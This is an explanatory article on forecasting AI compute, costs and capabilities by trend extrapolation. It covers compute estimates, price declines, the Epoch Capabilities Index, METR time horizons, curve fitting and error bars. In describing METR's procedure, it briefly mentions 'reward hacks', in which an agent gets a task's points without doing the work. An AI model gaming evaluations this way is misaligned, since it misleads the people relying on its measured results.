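# Trend extrapolation for forecasting AI compute, costs and capabilities

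## What is projected and where the data come from

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of a quantity and reads later values off it. The classic example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled about once a year. He projected that this would continue for a decade, reaching about 65,000 components in 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The trend has depended on the work of engineers and investors rather than on a law of physics, so a forecaster who extends it assumes that this work will continue.

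AI forecasters extrapolate trends partly because nobody has a good theory of how fast AI should improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, a policy research organisation. It lists trend extrapolation alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and "compute-centric" models, which also use trends in computing power as an input.

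Much of the data comes from three organisations. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps databases of AI models, chips and test scores and fits trends to them. AI Impacts, a smaller project, has collected long historical series, including the price of computing and the progress of many technologies outside AI, to find out how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents on software tasks and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete.

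### Growth rates and the log scale

Most of these quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each year. On a linear axis, such a series looks flat at first and then rises steeply, and the early points are unreadable. A quantity that starts at y₀ and grows by a factor g each year reaches y₀ × g^t after t years. Its logarithm is log y₀ + t × log g, which is a straight line in t. On a log scale, steady growth therefore appears as a straight line, a change in the growth rate appears as a bend, and an error of a factor of two takes up the same space anywhere on the chart.

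Forecasters usually quote the slope as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of g = 2^(12/T) a year, so T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g. A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and four months means 8 times. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a doubling time of nine months for new AI computing capacity, or 2.5 times a year. Small differences in T compound quickly. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies a quantity by about 11, and a four-month doubling time by 64.

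### Training compute and hardware

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers rarely publish it, so researchers estimate it in one of two ways.

One way to estimate training compute is from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text: two to produce a prediction and about four to work out the corrections. So compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. By this estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network on each token, only the active parameters count.

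The other way starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak actually achieved and the running time. For example, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in twelve weeks at 40% of that peak. When a developer discloses neither set of inputs, researchers guess them from prices, response speeds and chip purchases, and the errors multiply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, or doubled every five to six months.

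Hardware price-performance is easier to observe. Each data point is a chip's peak speed, taken from the maker's data sheet, divided by its inflation-adjusted price. The main source of error is number format. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a series that measures older chips in 16-bit arithmetic and newer ones in 8-bit shows a jump caused by the change in format. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 and 2024 that the price-performance of AI chips improves by 30% to 40% a year, far slower than training compute grows. Most of the growth in training compute has therefore come from buying more chips and running them for longer.

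### The price of a fixed level of performance

Price-performance measures how many operations a dollar buys, but not what a good answer costs. Epoch AI estimates that cost by tracking the lowest price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) over time. The main source, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 47% a quarter from 2023, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

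In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that an OpenAI reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, which they count as a 725-fold drop. Comparing the trend with older technologies, they find that the price of AI is falling six times as fast as the price of computing did from 1940 to 2001 (the dates are from Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If they are comparing slopes on a log scale, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

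The 13-fold yearly fall in price varies by task, from 7 to 10-fold for games to 16 to 19-fold for mathematics. It varies even more with the age of the performance level. When a level is new, its price falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. A forecast of the price of today's best performance in three years should therefore not simply compound the 13-fold rate. Some of the fall may also reflect subsidy rather than lower costs because, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the Roodman and Bye post, AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money.

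Other measures of the same market show much slower price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds several indices from 21,024 posted prices across 3,208 models. When Zhu followed each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. Adjusting for the quality of the models on sale raised the decline to 0.73 log points a year, roughly a halving. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the gap with Epoch AI's figures, which are per question and so already include it. The gap more likely arises because Epoch AI follows the cheapest option, while Zhu follows the whole market. A projection of "the price of AI" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster states which measure it extends.

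### Capability

Scores on a single test make a poor long-run measure of capability, because a benchmark separates good models from better ones for too short a time to support a trend. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions across many subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The scores level off because of the test's ceiling. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives one to three years as the usual time before a benchmark saturates in this way.

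Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model with capability far above the difficulty scores near 100%, and one far below it scores near zero. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande,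 to 0 and its slope to 1.

Ho and colleagues gave the fit no information about dates or compute, but the best models' capability still rose close to linearly with time, which is some reassurance that the scale measures something real. The rise was 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale's weak point is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, while on a multimodal one Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models have yet scored well.

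The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated version. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same formula and rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores on it rise with ECI. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A benchmark with a steep slope distinguishes well between models of similar capability but saturates quickly. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end give little information about its capability.

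In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the earlier fit with a Bayesian one, which gives each model a probability distribution instead of a single best value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says one reason was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new fit uses a statistical distribution that cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this step. Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, a model's ECI can also shift slightly when somebody tests a different model, so anyone scoring an old forecast needs to know which edition of the index it used.

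Bogaart and colleagues report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, released fifteen months earlier, a gain of about 19 points a year. This rate is calculated from two scores rather than from a fitted trend. Both models came out in the period of faster progress that began in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

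An ECI value means nothing in itself, and METR's time horizon was designed to mean something. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR takes over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically.
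2. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead.
3. It runs the AI agent six times on each task and checks the runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets the points without doing the work.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

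The chance of success on a task of length t is σ(β × (log h − log t)), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Ho and colleagues use the same formula, with capability in place of log h and difficulty in place of log t. METR measures difficulty by the time a task takes, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the models' scores. The two scales agree fairly well, with a linear fit from capability to the log of the horizon giving an R² of 0.85. METR estimates, as cited by Ho and colleagues, that the horizon has doubled every seven months over the longer run and possibly every four months since 2024.

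GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model worked. Its success varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so they probably overstate how long somebody who knows the code would need. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which is another form of saturation. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in the fitting that had affected its measurements.

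Developers have recently begun to publish pretraining loss as well, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released OpenAI's curve in November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's in December. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can help to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

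### Algorithmic efficiency

Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it as a residual, the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. Ho and colleagues write capability as C = k × log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

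Estimating k requires models that differ in size but not in method. Three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With that k, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This is equivalent to halving every four to five months.

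The sixfold figure is uncertain. Across the three families, estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because k differs between them. LLaMA 3.1 alone implies about 20 times a year, and Ho and colleagues say they do not know why. Their central estimate was 9 times a year when they looked at the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable ones.

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and many methods probably don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might cut compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If savings do grow with scale, part of the progress that analysts credit to algorithms happens only because compute also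 grew, and that progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

### When the compute figures are wrong

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

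A comment under the post shows how such an estimate goes wrong. Vladimir Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters, 120 training tokens per active parameter, and six operations per parameter per token. After the disclosure, Nesov's guess became about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the first estimate. Neither input looks absurd in either version. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices, using assumptions about profit margins and how busy the chips are. Nesov also changed the assumed number format from 8-bit to 16-bit.

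The effect on a compute trend depends on which points are wrong. If every point were four times too high, correcting them would lower the line but leave the growth rate unchanged. But developers used to publish the details and now mostly keep them secret, so the early points are reliable and the late ones are guesses. If a series appears to grow 4.5 times a year for three years, but its first point is correct and its last is four times too high, the real growth between those two points was about 2.8 times a year. A trend fitted to many points would change less if only one were wrong, but the error probably affects a whole run of recent models.

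Overestimating F makes the estimate of algorithmic efficiency too low, because b is what remains of capability after subtracting k × log F. In the same three-year example, correcting F raises the apparent efficiency gain from 6 times a year to about 9.5. The product of the two growth rates stays at 27, so the correction attributes more of the same rise in capability to algorithms and less to compute. Kaplan similarly concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The sixfold estimate predates the 2026 models, so the disclosure does not show that it is wrong, but any similar overestimates for the 2024 and 2025 models would have lowered it.

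Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. If so, a trend through each year's largest training run could still hold, but a trend through the most capable models at each date would need to come down. Analysts have often treated the two as the same series. Company spending on compute can't show how much compute went into training, because it also pays for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the released models stayed under 10^26 during that growth.

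## Choosing a curve and a stretch of history to fit

A forecaster has to choose a family of curves and decide how far back the fitted data should go. Either choice can change the projection more than any single data point does. Most of the published argument about these choices concerns METR's time horizons.

### The candidate curves

An exponential is a straight line in logs, log y = a + b × t. The case for it is strongest when the inputs themselves grow by a constant factor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a derivation for the time horizon, following Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a task has n steps and the model fails at each one independently with probability ε. The model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it completes with probability q has

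n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε steps.

The 50% horizon is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step, and 693 steps at 0.1%. Error rates typically fall as a power of training compute, so if compute grows exponentially, the error rate falls exponentially and the horizon rises exponentially. If compute grew more slowly, so would the horizon.

The derivation assumes that all tasks of a given length are equally hard, which is false. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if length alone determined a model's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Exponential growth still appears in many domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times from about 3 months for competition mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's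 self-driving software, and no domain in which growth was slower than exponential.

A logistic curve has the formula

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first, stops steepening at the inflection point t₀, where it has reached half its ceiling L, and then levels off toward L. It suits a quantity with a known limit, such as a test score or the share of households that own a car.

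A piecewise fit lets the growth rate change at a break date t*:

log y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t*).

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Adding a break makes sense if something identifiable changed around that date, such as the arrival of reasoning models with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. A forecaster can also search for the date that gives the smallest error. But the two extra parameters, c and t*, will almost always improve the fit to past data, even if nothing changed.

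In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time itself shrinks. The usual formula is a hyperbola, y = A / (T − t), where y doubles each time the remaining time to the date T halves. Because y reaches infinity at T, the formula can only approximate a real trend for a while. A milder version adds a time-squared term to the straight line fitted to the logarithm of y. The usual reason to expect such growth is feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

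Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests another reason, specific to time horizons. Long projects break down into shorter pieces more easily than short tasks do. An agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size by splitting them among copies of itself. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, but might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

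METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fit the data much better than the other two. It rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing.

### Scores and horizons with a ceiling

A straight line through test scores eventually passes 100%. On MMLU, a line through GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 rises 14 points a year and passes 100% in 2024.

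The standard remedy is to convert each score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which have no upper or lower limit, and fit the line to those. This "logistic transform" turns the S-curve into a straight line. Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 units, and going from 90% to 99% adds another 2.4, although the second step is much smaller on the raw scale. The two MMLU scores become −0.25 and 1.85, so the line rises by 0.70 a year and projects 96% for 2025. GPT-4.1 actually scored 90.2%. Part of the error comes from assuming a ceiling of 100%. With a ceiling of 93.5%, to allow for the exam's faulty questions, the same calculation gives 92%.

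For a test, the ceiling is at least roughly known. Nobody knows whether the time horizon has one, so a logistic fit has to estimate L from the data, and data from before the inflection point barely constrain it. Well before t₀, the logistic formula reduces to

y ≈ (L × e^(−k × t₀)) × e^(kt).

The early data determine only the product in brackets, not L and t₀ separately. With a seven-month doubling time, raising the ceiling L tenfold and moving the inflection point t₀ 23 months later leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

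A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by a proportion y/L, where y is the logistic's current value and L is its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the gap is 10%. At the inflection point it is 50%, so the exponential is twice as high as the logistic. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in both directions, so even at the inflection point the gap is often no larger than the uncertainty in one model's time horizon. Results from several models together could reveal the gap sooner. METR warns that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

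### How far back to fit

Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 wants to project the time horizon 13 months ahead. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, has a horizon of about 5 hours. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the projection is 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours. At four months, which METR considered a possible doubling time for the period since 2024, it is 5 × 2^(13/4), or about 48 hours. Both projections extend the same type of curve from the same starting point, and they differ only in the stretch of history used to estimate the doubling time.

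The recent rate seemed faster for a while before the evidence was clear. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. The last figure is based on less than eight months of releases.

Short windows give noisy estimates of the slope. If n points are spread evenly over T years and scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the standard error of the slope is about s × √12 / (T × √n). When models come out at a steady rate, n is proportional to T, so halving the window multiplies the error by about 2.8. A long window reduces this error but includes years when developers worked with different methods and budgets. A short window is much easier to justify if the forecaster can name what changed and expects the change to last.

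### The logistic fit to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's raw time horizons for 15 models, each among the best at its release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, which had already passed when they wrote in February 2026. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

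They also propose a model with two components, base ability and reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. In the main version, each component follows its own logistic curve over time. The estimated inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from larger models and more data were running out just as reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the overall curve rising. Progress would then level off unless another breakthrough of similar size followed.

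Ge and colleagues prove that if ability is the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and then plateaus. The proportional growth rate of ability is the sum of the components' rates, and each component's rate falls toward zero as its curve flattens. Growth in the theorem's simplified model can only slow down, whereas the growth METR measured sped up after 2023. The fitted model allows growth to speed up because its reasoning factor starts at 1 and can add growth later.

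Ge and colleagues compared the fits by calculating each one's mean squared error on the horizons. The square root of each mean squared error gives a typical error in minutes.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Square root (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two components, logistic | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two components, spline (a flexible curve) | 511.80 | 23 |
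| Two components, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. METR fitted its exponential to log horizons, where a 20% error counts the same for every model. Squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-4's horizon in these data was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 173 minutes, so predicting twice the actual horizon for GPT-4 adds about as much error as being 3% off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Ge and colleagues chose the single logistic curve to minimise this squared error, and it has one more parameter than the exponential.

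The two-component exponential in the bottom row includes METR's exponential as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so in principle it could have fitted the horizons just as well. Its error is eight times larger, probably because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. The errors therefore depend on what each model was fitted to as well as on the shape of its curve.

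Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the loss functions differ, and note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also say that the multiplicative assumption needs validation and that a model with only two components leaves out a lot. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show that existing forecasts are fragile rather than offer a rigorous one of their own.

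The single logistic curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 6, 2025. The models on either side of that date were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109 minutes, so the curve was at about 100 minutes. The ceiling is an estimate from these two points, not a parameter from the paper.

Later models soon passed that ceiling, so the single curve's plateau did not happen. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but is missing from the 15 models, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide to rule the ceiling out. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's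 horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5 hours, still below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

The apparent slowdown also depends on leaving out Opus 4.5. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon doubled about every 247 days, slower than the long-run trend. If the period ends at Opus 4.5 instead, the doubling time is about 137 days, faster than the trend.

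The two-component model is harder to dismiss. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, so Opus 4.6 is not evidence for one over the other. By then METR's tasks could hardly measure the best models. Nguyen and Fithian report that the last point on METR's chart was Claude Mythos in May 2026, the same month METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours. In the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

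Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar view of the data using a different method. Moss fitted four curves to METR's results on the newer tasks. The curves fitted about equally well, with nearly identical calibration, but gave very different forecasts. The horizons alone do seem insufficient for choosing among the curves. That choice takes outside evidence, such as whether compute will keep growing and whether developers are finding new methods.

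### How much the measurements move the trend

In January 2026, METR replaced its tasks with a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The total grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

On the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days (about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven), though METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in that fit. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

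Applying each doubling time to the earlier example, 5 hours growing for 13 months, gives these projections:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Projection | Doubling time, new tasks | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 196 days | 20 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 41 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 110 hours |

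The starting year matters more than the choice of tasks, but the tasks matter more as the window gets shorter.

Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) tried other reasonable analyses on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its estimated horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Replacing the logistic success curve with alternatives lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

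Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. In one test in the note, METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, when in fact it had failed some, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve puts the chance of failure on very easy tasks near zero, so when a model does fail some, the best fit is a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length.

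The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since the highest values in noisy data are usually too high. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

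ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about how long humans take on tasks affects the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

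The contrast arises because the line is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error in only the newest model's horizon does change the slope, but the effect is limited over a long window. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling time of 138 days. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% lengthens the doubling time to only about 153 days.

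Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the trend would understate growth.

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the log of its length, so each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and got better predictions on held-out tasks. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with log length elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

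Where difficulty rises little with task length, a small gain in ability can make a model's horizon appear to jump. A bend in the trend can therefore come from the tasks instead of the models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's exponential growth. Their estimates of ability, after rescaling, matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The risk of a bend caused by the tasks is greater for projections beyond METR's longest tasks, about 30 hours, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate there.

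### The bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI offers a check that does not depend on human task times. It is already on a log-odds scale, so steady progress is a straight line, and forecasters fit a piecewise trend to the scores without taking logs. Epoch AI's break date of April 2024 is consistent with the shorter doubling times that METR finds for recent years. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started the speed-up, because o1-preview came out five months later. But few models set a new record in any one year, so the fit probably can't date the break to within a few months. A break in late 2024 would be more consistent with reasoning models having started the speed-up.

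Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models now top the index. A rough trend line can be drawn through the two models that define the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated to June 2024, the line rises about 18 points a year and reaches 172 in November 2026. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is slightly above the line, but not by enough to suggest a second break. If progress had begun to level off in mid-2026, as in the two-component model, a score below the line would have been more likely.

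## Stating the uncertainty and allowing for breaks in the trend

A fitted curve gives a single number for each future date. To estimate how far off it might be, a forecaster needs a model of how real series deviate from their trends.

### Error bars from a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built such a model for the cost of technologies. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

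log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock.

This is a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the series continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line. The forecast for t years ahead is the latest value plus t times the average yearly change over the past m years.

Call the standard deviation of the shocks K, the one-year noise. The forecast can miss for two reasons. Future shocks accumulate, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute t × K². The drift is also only an estimate, with variance K²/m, and t years of the wrong drift contribute t² × K²/m. The typical error is therefore

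K × √(t + t²/m).

With seven years of data, and so six yearly changes, the typical forecast error is about 1.1 times K one year ahead and 3 times K five years ahead. In forecasts more than six years ahead, most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same six changes, so a 95% interval should extend about 2.6 typical errors on each side of the forecast instead of the usual 2.

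Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. From each possible past year, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so the shocks cancel out less. A version of the formula in which 0.63 of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change matched the errors well. With six past changes, this carry-over raises the five-year error from 3 times K to about 3.9 times K and barely affects the one-year error.

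The test made the method look a little better than it should have. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. Someone forecasting partway through that record would not have known which ones to drop.

They also found that progress is noisier in faster-improving technologies, with K roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log units. For AI chips whose price-performance improves 35% a year (0.30 in log units), K is about 0.25. Extrapolating the trend gives a 4.5-fold improvement over five years. With autocorrelation and six past changes, the typical error is a factor of 2.6, so about two-thirds of outcomes should fall between 1.7-fold and 12-fold. This assumes that progress in AI chips is as noisy as in other technologies improving at that speed.

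Forecasters more often run a regression of the logarithm on the date and shade its confidence band. That band covers only the uncertainty about where the line lies. A prediction interval adds the scatter of individual points around the line, but the regression still treats every deviation as temporary. If the series is really a random walk, the fitted line also follows much of the past wandering, which makes the noise look small. With seven yearly points from a random walk, the regression's standard error five years ahead averages about 1.2 times K for the confidence band and 1.4 times K for the prediction interval, compared with 3 times K from the random-walk formula.

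AI capability scores are a mixed case, because part of their noise is measurement error, which does not accumulate. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value, so any error in that value carries into the forecast. This is a serious drawback when the latest time horizon is as uncertain as Claude Opus 4.6's was.

### How often trends break

Farmer and Lafond did not model changes in the drift, but some of their series contain them, so their measured errors include the effect of ordinary breaks. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for breaks directly. It measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10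 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. It calls a jump robust if, in its judgement, the new point clearly departs from any plausible continuation of the old trend.

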